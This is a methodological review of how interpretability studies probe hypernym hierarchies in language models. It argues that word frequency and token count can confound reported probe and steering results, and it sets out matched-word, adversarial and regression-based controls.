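The hypernym and hyponym classes differ in whether the more general word comes first or second. Relative frequency is a strong clue to the order, since the more frequent word is the hypernym in about 73% of WordNet pairs without compounds. On pairs like those, a probe that recognised every hierarchical pair but used only frequency to tell the order would score about 73% on each class.

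Llama's peaks of 75% and 84% are somewhat higher, but each comes from whichever of the 32 layers scored best on the test pairs. The accuracies averaged over layers were 66% and 80%, and their mean is 73%. The exact match is a coincidence, because the probe also confused hierarchical pairs with other classes and the two studies used different pairs. Still, a probe could reach accuracies in this range even if the model did not encode generality.

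A linear probe may still be able to tell which of the two words is more frequent after the hidden states are averaged over the sentence. Before the first layer, it can't, because the average contains the same tokens in either order. After that, each token's hidden state draws on the tokens before it, so the first word affects more positions than the second. Suppose one coordinate of the average contains 0.3 times the first word's Zipf score plus 0.2 times the second's, and another coordinate has these weights the other way round. A linear probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives 0.1 times the difference between the scores. With "animal" at 5 and "beagle" at 3, the result is 0.2 if "animal" comes first and −0.2 if "beagle" does. Information about which word is more general would have to survive the averaging in the same way, so this design gives it no advantage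 over frequency.

The average also reveals the total token count. If A and B are single tokens, the four other words of "The word A relates to B" make up two thirds of the average. If B splits into three tokens, they make up half. The token count can't reveal the order of A and B, because swapping them doesn't change it, but it could help to separate hierarchical pairs from antonyms or unrelated pairs if those contain shorter or more common words.

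Diera and Scherp then swapped the words in each test pair and exchanged the hypernym and hyponym labels to match. This test left out synonyms and antonyms, which probably explains the higher accuracies.

| Model | Hypernym pairs, original | Hypernym pairs, reversed | Hyponym pairs, original | Hyponym pairs, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 69% | 60% | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 71% | 63% | 74% | 45% |
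| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 89% | 65% |

A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer before and after the swap, so it would misclassify the reversed version of every pair it had classified correctly. The results rule out such a probe, but not one that relies on relative frequency, because swapping "animal" and "beagle" also swaps their frequencies. A probe that always labeled the more frequent word as the hypernym would score the same on the original and reversed pairs.

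The drops must therefore have another cause. Diera and Scherp interpret the larger drop for hyponyms as a sign that models represent the two directions unevenly. But the hypernym and hyponym classes contained different word pairs, so the probe could partly recognise a class by its words, whatever their order. For example, if the hyponym pairs contained rarer words overall, the probe could still use that rarity to predict "hyponym" after the swap. The paper's examples also attach the hypernym label to dog–animal in one place and to animal–dog in another, so it is unclear which order is harder for the probe.

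Diera and Scherp also edited the model's features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. They trained a probe on these features and selected the few hundred with the largest weights for each relation. In Llama, adding the hypernym features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe labelled as hypernyms by 69 percentage points. Removing them from real hypernym pairs changed the probe's label from right to wrong for 35% of those pairs. For hyponyms, the figures were 75 points and 41%.

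These edits cannot show whether the probe used generality or frequency. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of features, so changing the features with the largest weights is bound to change the score. Editing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, but that would also be true if the selected features encoded frequency. Diera and Scherp note that they measured the effect on the probe, not on the words the model predicts.

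### Specific concepts and early layers

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, measured the effect on the model's predictions. They claimed that models store specific concepts in earlier layers than general ones.

Almeida and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. One prompt was "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric" and the other was "The color of a cherry is". For each layer separately, they copied the hidden state at "turmeric" into the position of "cherry" and measured how much the score for "yellow" rose. They then took a weighted average of the five layers with the largest effects. The weights were proportional to e raised to the size of the effect, so a layer whose effect was one point larger counted 2.7 times as much. A concept's position is the average over the nouns grouped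 under it.

Almeida and colleagues used 892 such prompts about animals, food and trees. Grok-3, a language model from xAI, had arranged the WordNet nouns into hierarchies. They compared each general concept with the concepts directly below it in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The share of comparisons in which the specific concept came first was usually between 61% and 78%, but it varied widely. For trees, the specific concept came first in 40 of 45 comparisons in Gemma 2 9B but in only 10 of 45 in Llama 2 7B. The 45 comparisons involve six general concepts, so an error in the position of one affects seven or eight comparisons. The significance tests treat the comparisons as independent and so probably overstate the evidence.

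Frequency could produce the same order. Almeida and colleagues tested for an association with word counts from the Brown corpus. They left out trees because the corpus, at about a million words, lacked most of the tree words. Of the other 12 combinations of model and category, six showed a significant association, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. In four of the six, the hyponyms that came later than their hypernym were more frequent than the other hyponyms, which suggests that common words have their effect in later layers.

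Hypernyms also tend to be more common than their hyponyms. If common words peak later, hypernyms will tend to peak later than hyponyms, which is the main result. Almeida and colleagues suggest that frequency may explain why the hierarchy is clearer in some cases than in others, but frequency could also help create the hierarchy. Comparing general and specific concepts of equal average frequency would show how much of the order remains.

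Token count is a less likely explanation. Almeida and colleagues averaged the hidden states of a split word's pieces. Models need several layers to combine these pieces, so the patch should work at later layers for split words. Specific words are probably split more often, which would make them peak later and work against the result.

The turmeric example has a different problem. The first prompt already contains the word "yellow", so the hidden state at "turmeric" may carry the colour over from the sentence. The patch would then show when the model copies information from the context, not where it stores the concept.

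### Linear maps from children to parents

Sakata and colleagues tested a parent claim on places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. Many of the names have several tokens.

They started from prompts in which the name of a child concept, such as Tokyo, comes before the name of its parent, Japan. Let s be the hidden state at the child's last token in one layer, and o the average hidden state over the parent's tokens in a later layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, these were layers 12 and 21 of 32. The model computes o from s in a complicated way, but for small changes in s the relation is approximately linear:

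o ≈ Ws + b.

The matrix W measures how much each coordinate of o changes when a coordinate of s changes slightly. Sakata and colleagues calculated W and b for eight examples and averaged them, making a separate map for each domain and each step in the hierarchy.

They then ran the map backwards to turn each parent into a direction among the child vectors:

v = the average of W†(o − b) over the parent's examples, rescaled to length 1.

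W† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest dimensions of the map, 160 for Llama 3.1 8B. The predicted parent of a new child is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state. Sakata and colleagues tested each map on branches they had not used to fit it. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

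On Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent 75% of the time on average. Directions from a linear classifier reached 55%, and averaging each parent's child vectors reached 40%. The table also shows how often Sakata and colleagues could use the directions to steer the model to a different parent, and how many lowest-level items they kept after filtering out facts the model had not learned.

| Domain | Correct parent | Successful steering | Lowest-level items kept |
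|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 68% | 90% |
| Research topics | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| People | 89% | 64% | 90% |
| Organizations | 93% | 57% | 83% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% | 84% |

Accuracy fell below 2% when parents were shuffled within a level, which is strong evidence that the original accuracies depend on each child's particular parent. The shuffle kept the number of children per parent the same where possible, so a method would have scored about as well as before if it always guessed the parent with the most children, or if its directions favoured certain parents for every child, for example because of their token counts.

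The test doesn't support a claim about levels in the hierarchy, because the method is given the step of the hierarchy in advance and all the candidates are on the same level. It has to choose between Japan and China as the parent of Tokyo, but it doesn't have to identify Tokyo as more specific than Japan.

Sakata and colleagues also plotted the parent directions and found that the main axes often separated the levels within a branch. This looks more like evidence for a claim about levels, but the directions for different levels came from separate maps, which could themselves explain the separation. Word frequency could also explain it, since the plots do not control for frequency.

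The shuffle also can't show whether the model identifies a parent from surface cues or from deeper knowledge. In one case, the model correctly placed "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior" under "Information Systems", but the two names share a word. The spelling of a place name can likewise suggest a country. Shuffling the parents removes these cues along with any deeper knowledge, because the cues depend on the particular pairing of child and parent. They would probably help less with research topics than one might expect, because accuracy there is low.

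The choice of vectors seems reasonable for names with several tokens. Using the child's last token avoids the effect of token count on averages, and judging by Kaplan and colleagues' results, a Llama model has usually combined the pieces of a word by about layer 12. For the parents, Sakata and colleagues averaged over tokens, which probably makes names such as "baseball player" and "soccer player" harder to tell apart because half of each average comes from the same word.

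Sakata and colleagues gave each model multiple-choice questions and kept only the items it answered correctly. This prevents them from blaming the representation for facts the model never learned, and it probably removes many rare names. The 75% accuracy therefore applies only to facts the model can already report.

Some of the remaining answers may have been lucky guesses. Suppose the model had learned some of the answers and guessed the rest at random from five options. To get 44% of the research topics right, it would need to have learned about 30% and guessed another 14% correctly. Nearly a third of the topics that passed the filter would then be lucky guesses, compared with about 3% of the places. This could explain part of the low accuracy for research topics.

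### What successful steering shows about frequency

Sakata and colleagues tried to steer a model from one parent concept to another by subtracting the old parent's direction from the child's hidden state and adding the new parent's. They made this change in every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the hidden state's length. They counted steering as successful if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one, which happened 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate rose to 80% with plain sentences such as "X is a Y", without multiple-choice options, so it depends on the prompt as well as the directions.

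For a parent with several tokens, the score was the probability of its least likely token. Multiplying the probabilities would have penalised longer names more heavily, since every extra token lowers the product. The minimum still tends to be lower for longer names, because each extra token is another chance of a low value. Two names can also tie, as when "Western" is the least likely token in both "Western Asia" and "Western Africa", and the attempt to steer from one to the other then counts as a failure.

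Pushes of the same length in random directions succeeded only 0.14% of the time, so a push of that size is not enough by itself. This comparison is a weak test for frequency effects, though. Random directions are almost at right angles to any frequency direction, so pushing along them barely changed how strongly the model favoured common words.

Frequency can contribute to steering most directly when the push is at the position where the model predicts the next word. As with Choe and colleagues' animal direction, adding a vector δ to the final hidden state there changes the log odds of a target word t against a source word s by

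δᵀ(γ(t) − γ(s)).

Suppose δ contains b times the frequency direction m, for which mᵀγ(y) ≈ log p(y). That part adds b log(p(t)/p(s)) to the log odds. If the target is more common than the source, a positive b helps the steering succeed, even if δ contains no information about the hierarchy.

Steering in both directions between the same two words does not solve this. Suppose each word's concept direction contains k times its own log frequency along m. Subtracting the source's direction from the target's then gives b = k log(p(t)/p(s)), so the contribution to the log odds is

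k [log(p(t)/p(s))]².

The contribution from frequency is positive whichever word is more common, and zero only if the two are equally frequent. If one is ten times as common as the other and k is 0.5, frequency multiplies the odds of the target by about 14 in both directions. This is because steering toward the more common word makes common words in general more likely, and steering toward the rarer one does the same for rare words.

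Directly raising the scores of common words at the output is an unlikely explanation for Sakata and colleagues' results. They edited the hidden state at the child's name, several tokens before the model gave its answer. Editing only layers 1 to 10 still worked 40% of the time, but editing only layers 21 to 30 worked 0.2% of the time. The edits must have changed what the model read from the name as it processed later tokens. Frequency could still have played a part in that process.

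In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's top answer stayed the same in 86% of the failed attempts to change it. This also suggests that the directions do not mainly favour common names, because if they did, the model should have switched more often to a common but wrong parent.

Some edits also changed predictions further up the hierarchy. After Sakata and colleagues steered Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia as its region and Africa over Asia as its continent. When the new country was on a different continent, the predicted country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and the continent each stayed correct 85% of the time. A general preference for common names would not easily produce both results.

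The directions were not entirely specific, however. When Sakata and colleagues applied the same edits to items that belonged to neither the old nor the new parent, 21% of the model's correct answers became wrong.

They also tested whether popularity affected steering, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency in the training text. Across the four models, the combined popularity of the child and the new parent correlated with success at between 0.13 and 0.22, so a linear effect would explain less than 5% of the variation in success. This makes a large effect of overall popularity unlikely. But the formula above depends on how much more common the target is than the source, and the analysis didn't test that difference directly because it left out the popularity of the old parent.

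A test with frequency-matched targets would do that. For each child, a researcher would choose an old parent, a new parent and a decoy, all at the same level of the hierarchy, with the same frequency in the training text and the same token count. Steering would count as successful only if the model then ranked the new parent above both the old parent and the decoy. Steering that affected only frequency would shift all three names equally, so it could not favour the new parent. The researcher would then swap the new parent and the decoy, in case the model already preferred one of them before steering.

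Sakata and colleagues' ranking test comes closer to this than their main measure does, because it checks whether the new parent ranks above every other option, including other common names. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent ranked first in 1% of cases before steering and 31% afterwards. But the researchers did not match the options for frequency, so a common new parent could still have had an advantage.

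Frequency is a greater danger for a generality direction, because a push toward common words can look like a move up the hierarchy. With invented Zipf scores in brackets, three comparisons show how the choice of words matters:

| Comparison | Push toward generality | Push toward common words |
|---|---|---|
| animal (5) against beagle (3) | animal gains | animal gains |
| animal (5) against dog (5) | animal gains | no change |
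| canine (3) against dog (5) | canine gains | canine loses |

If a direction mixes generality and frequency, intervening along it still makes "animal" more likely relative to "dog", because the two words are matched in frequency. This comparison can therefore show that the direction contains some generality. Testing whether generality outweighs frequency requires a hypernym that is rarer than its hyponym, such as "canine" for "dog". "Canine" becomes more likely relative to "dog" only if the generality part is stronger. WordNet has enough such pairs for a large test.

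## Controlled comparisons: matched words and single-token vocabularies

One way to control for frequency is to test a hypernym that is rarer than its hyponym, such as "canine" for "dog". More generally, a researcher can choose words so that the groups or pairs being compared match in frequency and token count. A probe that used only those two properties would then do no better than guessing.

The right matching depends on the claim. For a level claim, the general words as a group should have the same frequency distribution as the specific words, regardless of which chains they come from. For a direction claim, the two words in each pair must be similar in frequency. Equal group averages are not enough, because the hypernym could be slightly more common in 90% of the pairs and much rarer in the other 10%. For a parent claim, researchers should match frequency across the children of different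 parents and across the candidate parents.

### Choosing a frequency source

The best word counts come from the model's own training text, but few developers publish it. A common substitute is wordfreq, a software package that combines counts from several kinds of text.

The corpus has to be large enough to estimate the frequencies of rare words. A word at 2 on the Zipf scale occurs about ten times in the 100 million words of the British National Corpus, whose counts are available in UCREL's *Frequency lists*. With a count of ten, the standard error from chance variation is about 0.14 for the Zipf score and about 0.19 for the difference between two such words. Requiring the two scores to be within 0.2 of each other would therefore do little to ensure that the words' true frequencies are that close.

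The frequency list also has to contain the words in the hierarchy. *A Frequency Dictionary of Contemporary American English* (Davies and Gardner) is based on a corpus of 385 million words but covers only the 5,000 most common words, of which 2,590 are nouns. That is too few for the lower levels of most hierarchies.

Frequency counts should be for the exact word form in the prompt. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) presents a frequency-controlled test of grammar and uses separate counts for "walks", "walked" and "walking". A probe that reads the hidden state at "dogs" likewise needs the count for "dogs".

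Reporting Zipf scores is better than calling words common or rare, because researchers draw the line in different places. The University of Nottingham's lookup page for word frequencies in British television subtitles classes scores of 4 to 7 as high. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) puts the boundary between high and low at 5, so a word with a score of 4.5 would be rare by its definition but common by Nottingham's.

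### Pairing words by frequency

The simplest way to match pairs is to keep only those in which the hypernym and hyponym have nearly the same frequency. Suppose the hypernym's Zipf score minus the hyponym's follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean difference must then be about 0.62 for the hypernym to be the more common word in 73% of pairs, as it is in WordNet. The table shows how many pairs would remain at several tolerances for the frequency difference.

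| Largest difference allowed | Pairs kept | Accuracy of picking the more frequent word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 64% |
| no limit | 100% | 73% |

Even with a strict tolerance, the frequency rule does slightly better than chance, because the hypernym is still the more common word in more than half of the remaining pairs. A tolerance of 0.5 allows one word to be three times as common as the other.

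Mirroring the frequency differences works better for claims about direction. For each pair in which the hyponym is more common, the researcher finds another in which the hypernym is more common by the same amount. The frequency rule is right for one pair and wrong for the other, so it scores exactly 50%. Under the same assumptions, mirroring keeps about 54% of the pairs, four times as many as a tolerance of 0.2.

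The next table applies the method to six pairs with invented Zipf scores.

| Hypernym | Hyponym | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal (5.0) | dog (5.0) | 0 | keep |
| animal (5.0) | beagle (3.0) | +2.0 | keep, mirrors canine–dog |
| canine (3.0) | dog (5.0) | −2.0 | keep, mirrors animal–beagle |
| bird (5.0) | robin (3.7) | +1.3 | keep, mirrors vehicle–car |
| vehicle (4.5) | car (5.8) | −1.3 | keep, mirrors bird–robin |
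| fish (5.0) | trout (3.7) | +1.3 | drop, no partner left |

Pairs in which the hyponym is more common than its hypernym are easiest to find when the hyponym is a basic-level word. Brown's example of "quadruped" and "dog" uses frequencies from a printed count.

The training words need to be matched as well as the test words. A probe trained on unmatched words can learn to use frequency. On a matched test set, frequency then only adds noise to the probe's scores, so the probe may do badly even though the model encodes generality. If the training words are matched, frequency does not predict the label, and the probe is unlikely to learn to use it. Matching the average log frequency of the two groups also removes the frequency component from a difference of means.

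### Crossing generality with frequency

To test a claim about hierarchy levels, a researcher can choose both common and rare words at each level. Wang used a similar design to study how repeating a word in a prompt affects the model's predictions, though the study does not test hierarchies. Wang chose 261 English nouns, balanced across four groups: concrete and common, concrete and rare, abstract and common, and abstract and rare.

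A hierarchy study could replace concreteness with generality. Suppose a probe gives these average scores for generality, with one example word per group:

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| General | animal, 0.9 | canine, 0.4 |
| Specific | dog, 0.6 | beagle, 0.1 |

Comparing only common general words with rare specific ones would give a difference of 0.8. In the full table, generality accounts for 0.3 of that difference and frequency for 0.5. The specific words still differ in depth, since "dog" is a level above "beagle". The most common specific words often come from the middle of the hierarchy, so a researcher also has to match depth across the columns.

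White and Arase used three frequency bands instead of two groups. Zipf scores ran from 3.5 to 5.5 in the highest band, from 2.4 to 3.2 in the middle one and from 1.2 to 2.2 in the lowest. The words they used had median scores of 4.05, 2.85 and 1.85, respectively. Their example sentences use "daughter", "widower" and "songster", from the highest band to the lowest.

They then tested whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the highest band to the lowest in seven models without instruction tuning. The largest drops came where the answer depended on knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a noun refers to a male or a female. Identifying a word's hypernym also depends on such knowledge, so results for hierarchies may vary more across bands. Matching words within several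 bands would show whether a probe fails only on words that the model has barely learned.

### Single-token vocabularies

Researchers can control for token count by using only single-token words. Each word then has its own unembedding vector, so they don't have to choose among the pieces of a split word.

Which words a single-token restriction keeps depends on the tokenizer. Of Wang's 261 nouns, 258 were single tokens for the SmolLM2 models but only 182 for Phi-3.5-mini, and about 168 were single tokens for every model in the English comparison. None of the Chinese candidates were single tokens for the multilingual model XLM-R. Comparisons across models need to use the shared list, because otherwise a difference between two models could come from the different words they were tested on.

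Whether a noun is a single token can also depend on whether a space precedes it. Many tokenizers have one token for "dog" at the start of a text and another for "dog" after a space. Wang accepted a noun if either form was a single token, but only the form in the prompt matters for a probe.

Restricting a tree to single-token words can change its depth labels. Nava and Wyart removed WordNet concepts without an eligible word and joined each remaining concept to its nearest remaining ancestor. The longer WordNet path from dog to animal has seven steps, but if "mammal" were the only eligible word between them, dog would be two steps below animal. Depth therefore depends partly on the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the same word can have different depths in trees built for different tokenizers.

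Single-token words can still differ greatly in frequency. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in different models. The neighbours overlapped more for common words, and this held when they kept only words that were single tokens for all the models. It also held within a single part of speech.

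Bangachev and colleagues attribute their result to noisier vectors for rare words, with the noise roughly proportional to one over the square root of frequency. A word ten times rarer would then have about 3.2 times as much noise. They did not test hierarchies, but if words for specific concepts are rarer than words for general ones, a probe may identify the parents of the specific ones less accurately even when every word is a single token.

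A less strict option is to require equal token counts, so that a two-token hypernym is paired with a two-token hyponym. This keeps more rare words than a single-token vocabulary does, but the model may still combine the tokens of one word better than those of the other.

### Balance checks and held-out branches

Keeping only single-token words can undo the balance between matched groups of words. If a tokenizer splits mainly rare words, this filter will remove more words from the specific group than from the general one. Researchers therefore need to recheck the final list for each tokenizer.

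Two groups of words can have equal averages and still be unbalanced. If half the general words have a Zipf score of 2, the other half have 6 and all the specific words have 4, both groups average 4, but a nonlinear probe could still separate them perfectly by frequency. A check for balance should compare the whole distributions of frequency, length and token count.

The researcher also has to decide which words to hold out for testing. A random split of pairs can put "beagle" and "dog" in the training set and "beagle" and "animal" in the test set, so the probe has already been trained on "beagle" as the more specific word. Cao and colleagues describe a related leak in tests of whether a probe has learned that hypernymy is transitive. If the data include beagle–dog, dog–animal and beagle–animal, the probe can learn the third pair directly, so they recommend using only direct pairs for such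 tests.

Holding out whole branches is stricter. A researcher could train on animals and plants and test on tools and vehicles, so that no test word has a close relative in the training set. Hypernyms and hyponyms then have to be matched within each branch. If hypernyms are more common than their hyponyms among animals but less common among tools, the combined list might be perfectly balanced. A probe trained on animals could still learn to use frequency and then fail on tools.

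This design suits level and direction claims better than parent claims, because a probe trained without any bird words can't have learned which direction represents birds. To test a parent claim, the researcher has to hold out only some of each parent's children, or test a general mapping from children to parents, as Sakata and colleagues did.

### Matched random sets for WordNet categories

Another approach is to keep a category's words and compare the probe's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random sets of similar words. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for unembedding vectors in Pythia-160M, a small open model, to find out when during training the vectors begin to reflect WordNet's broad categories, such as nouns for animals.

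For each category, they trained a linear probe to separate its words from the rest of the vocabulary. They repeated this with random sets of tokens that matched the category in frequency, length, vector length, capitalisation and whether the token began with a space. In a further control, they shuffled the category labels among tokens similar in these ways.

At the end of training, the median balanced accuracy over 35 categories was 0.874. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of category words and the share of other tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. To beat the controls, a category's accuracy had to exceed the 95th percentile of both kinds of random result. The median threshold was about 0.60 at the end of training. All 35 categories beat the controls by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

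Frequency, length and the other matched properties therefore can't explain most of the accuracy, although the frequency counts came from a separate sample of text, not the training data. The random sets were not matched for part of speech, so a probe for animal nouns could owe some of its advantage to recognising nouns. The result supports a broad claim about category membership but does not test whether the vectors show how general a word is.

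He and colleagues also found leakage between training and test words. In the test sets, 37% of category tokens had a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the train-test split lowered the final median from 0.874 to 0.841. Accuracy for nouns that name relations fell to exactly 0.5, so the earlier success on that category, which had 24 tokens but only 14 different words, had come entirely from variants.

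The single-token rule excluded ten of WordNet's 45 categories because each had fewer than 20 suitable tokens left. One of the ten, with 13 tokens, was the category for the nouns at the top of the hierarchy. A study of generality would lose some of its most important words under the same rule.

### False hypernyms in BERT

Regneri and colleagues used matched false pairs in an early study of BERT. They took true pairs such as raven–bird from a collection of people's associations with everyday concepts and made two kinds of false pair. For one kind, they replaced the hypernym with a word at a similar level, as in raven–person. For the other, they replaced it with a sister term, which shares a hypernym with the first word, as in raven–crow.

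They put the pairs into five sentence patterns, such as "I like ravens and other birds", which gave 3,425 sentences per set. They dropped nouns that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, so token count could not distinguish the sets. From each remaining sentence they took 144 attention weights, numbers that determine how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. The paper names BERT-large as the model but describes 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which matches the smaller BERT-base, so it is unclear which model the results are for.

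A logistic regression on these weights identified the right set with 0.75 accuracy, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Its accuracy was 0.88 for separating true pairs from false hypernyms, 0.84 for separating true pairs from sister terms, and 0.85 for separating the two false sets from each other.

Frequency is a problem for these results because Regneri and colleagues always chose the most frequent candidate as the replacement word. This avoided rare words but did not match the replacements' frequency to that of the true hypernyms. If there are five candidates and their log frequencies are normally distributed, the most frequent one will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so "person" could easily be more common than the true hypernym it replaces. Choosing the candidate closest in frequency to the true hypernym would have been a better control.

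The comparison between the two false sets is the most vulnerable to a word frequency confound. Regneri and colleagues attribute the difference between these sets to the level of abstraction, since "ravens and other people" and "ravens and other crows" are about equally odd. But "people" is probably also much more common than "crows". The comparison between true and false hypernyms is better controlled because both words are at a similar level, and it is relevant to claims about parent concepts.

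Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that even there, the classifier may have detected sensible sentences instead of hypernymy. They also do not describe keeping all of a pair's sentences together in either the training or the test data, although each pair could appear in several patterns. The classifier may therefore have recognised some test pairs that it had seen in another pattern during training.

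### Frequency-adversarial test items

A researcher can divide the test items by whether frequency predicts the right answer, instead of removing frequency differences. Items for which frequency predicts the wrong answer are called frequency-adversarial.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, applied this method to entailment, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Whispering to someone entails talking to them, because "talk" is a hypernym of "whisper", but talking to someone does not entail whispering to them. Among WordNet verb pairs, the average frequency was 12.18 for hypernyms and 4.13 for hyponyms, in units scaled for readability. A few very common verbs can dominate such averages, so these figures do not show how often the hypernym is more common than its hyponym.

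Cheng and colleagues took their test items from the Levy/Holt dataset, which pairs statements that mention the same names but have different predicates, such as "bought" and "owns". They used pairs in which the entailment holds in only one direction. When the second statement followed from the first, its predicate had an average frequency of 24.29, compared with 9.97 for the first. When it did not follow, the averages were 6.53 for the second and 8.38 for the first. A model could do well by answering "yes" whenever the second predicate was more common than the first.

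Cheng and colleagues divided the items accordingly. The table gives AUC in percent, so guessing scores 50. The last two columns give results for the same models after further training on entailments between predicates, taken from entailment graphs.

| Model | Frequency agrees | Frequency-adversarial | Agrees, after tuning | Adversarial, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.74 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
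| DeepSeek-8B | 73.51 | 64.99 | 80.8 | 62.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.31 | 57.23 | 83.61 | 58.79 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.25 | 70.55 | 85.25 | 69.67 |

A rule that only checked which predicate was more common would score 100 on the first kind of item and 0 on the second. All the models stayed above 50 on the adversarial items, so they must have used other information too. But every model, including the largest, did worse when frequency favored the wrong answer.

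Tuning made the difference larger. LLaMA-3-8B gained 11.2 points on the items where frequency agreed with the answer and less than one point on the others. The average of the two scores rose from 67.9 to 73.9, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning about entailment because almost all of the gain came from items that frequency could solve. When the tuned model failed to recognise a true entailment, the first predicate was usually the more frequent one, with an average frequency of 69.18 compared with 23.45 for the second.

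The effect also appeared with a second training set. After tuning on RTE, an older set of entailment questions, LLaMA-3-8B scored 73.97 on items where frequency agreed with the correct answer, almost the same as before, but only 57.49 on adversarial items.

The two halves contain different predicates, so the adversarial items may also be harder for other reasons. An entailment from a common predicate to a rarer one may be less typical or less clear. That could explain some of the original difference, but it doesn't explain as well why tuning helped one half so much more than the other.

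These experiments show that models use frequency as a cue when they answer questions, but not what a probe reads from a model's vectors. A model could encode generality accurately and still rely on frequency in its answers. Probe studies can still use the same method. For example, a direction probe might be right for 85% of the pairs in which the hypernym is the more common word and 45% of the others. It would score about 74% on a natural mixture of WordNet pairs, and a reader could not tell from that score that the probe fails when frequency is misleading.

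Diera and Scherp's probe could be scored this way without new training, using only a frequency for each word. Reversing the order of the words, as they did in their test, did not separate the two explanations because each word kept its frequency.

### The limits of matching

Each matching requirement removes more word pairs. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 pairs and keeps the 13% whose Zipf scores differ by at most 0.2. If half of those also have equal token counts, and half of the remainder have equal length in letters, about 33 pairs are left. An accuracy of 70% on 33 pairs has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be close to chance.

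Psycholinguists faced this problem long before language models existed. In the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, Cutler (1981) asked whether they would be able to run any experiments at all in 1990. Probing researchers can test thousands of words without tiring human participants, but they are still limited by how few rare hypernyms English has.

Matching general and specific words for frequency can introduce a difference in style, because the words that remain are unusual. General words as rare as typical specific ones are often technical, like "canine" or "quadruped", while specific words as common as typical general ones are often everyday words, like "dog" or "car". A probe might therefore learn that technical words are general, which would be wrong for most of the vocabulary, since many rare specific words are technical too.

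Matching can also fail because of regression to the mean. A general word that looks rare in one corpus is often a little more common elsewhere, and a specific word that looks common is often a little rarer. Suppose general words have an average Zipf score of 4.5 and specific words 3.5, and 80% of the variation in the measured scores within each group reflects real differences in the model's training text. If the researcher picks words from both groups with a measured score of 4, their expected true scores are:

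- general: 4.5 + 0.8 × (4 − 4.5) = 4.1
- specific: 3.5 + 0.8 × (4 − 3.5) = 3.9

Although the measured frequencies match perfectly, a fifth of the original difference remains. Checking the final list against a second, independent corpus can reveal this, because the same difference of about 0.2 should appear there. Tightening the tolerance in the first corpus would not help.

Losing rare, specific words also limits the conclusion. A single-token list may contain "dog" and "horse" but few breeds. A successful probe then supports a claim about common concepts in the upper and middle levels of the hierarchy, where the model has had the most text to learn from, but leaves the lower levels untested.

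When too few verbs or adjectives fell within a frequency band, White and Arase used the nearest ones outside it, reported how many words met the original limits, and treated the affected results as descriptive. A hierarchy study could do the same for levels with few matches. It could instead keep all the words and adjust for frequency by regression, which avoids the shortage but requires an assumption about how frequency affects the scores.

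## Statistical controls: residualization, baseline probes and erasure

Matching discards most of the word pairs in a typical hierarchy, while statistical adjustment keeps them and estimates how much of a result frequency could have produced. A researcher can subtract what frequency predicts, compare the probe with one trained only on frequency, or edit the vectors so that a linear probe can no longer predict frequency from them. The same methods work for length and token count.

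### Regressing out frequency

Residualization removes from a variable the part that a regression on the confounds predicts. Let c stand for a word's confounds: its log frequency, length and token count. The researcher can apply the regression in three places:

- to the label y, such as depth: ỹ = y − (a + bᵀc)
- to each coordinate x_j of the word's vector: x̃_j = x_j − (a_j + b_jᵀc)
- to the score s of a trained probe: s̃ = s − (a_s + b_sᵀc)

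Least squares estimates the constants and weights separately for each regression. The residuals are linearly uncorrelated with the confounds across the words used for the fit.

Residualizing the label changes what it measures. Take a simplified chain of four words, with the invented Zipf scores used before:

| Word | Steps below animal | Zipf score | Depth predicted from frequency | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
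| animal | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| canine | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| dog | 2 | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| beagle | 3 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

Frequency no longer helps a probe trained to predict the residuals, because the residuals of the two common words average zero, and so do those of the two rare words. But "animal" and "canine" now have the same label, although "animal" is above "canine" in the hierarchy, because the residual is a word's depth relative to other words of the same frequency.

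Residualizing the vectors leaves the depth labels unchanged. It requires a frequency for every word, including the test words, because the amount the researcher subtracts from each vector depends on that word's frequency.

Adjusting the score takes the least work because the probe needs no retraining. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) analysed scores in a similar way. It trained a classifier on "up" as a preposition, applied it to verb + "up" phrases, and modelled the score as a function of each phrase's frequency and predictability. Higher frequency and higher predictability both lowered the score in all four language models.

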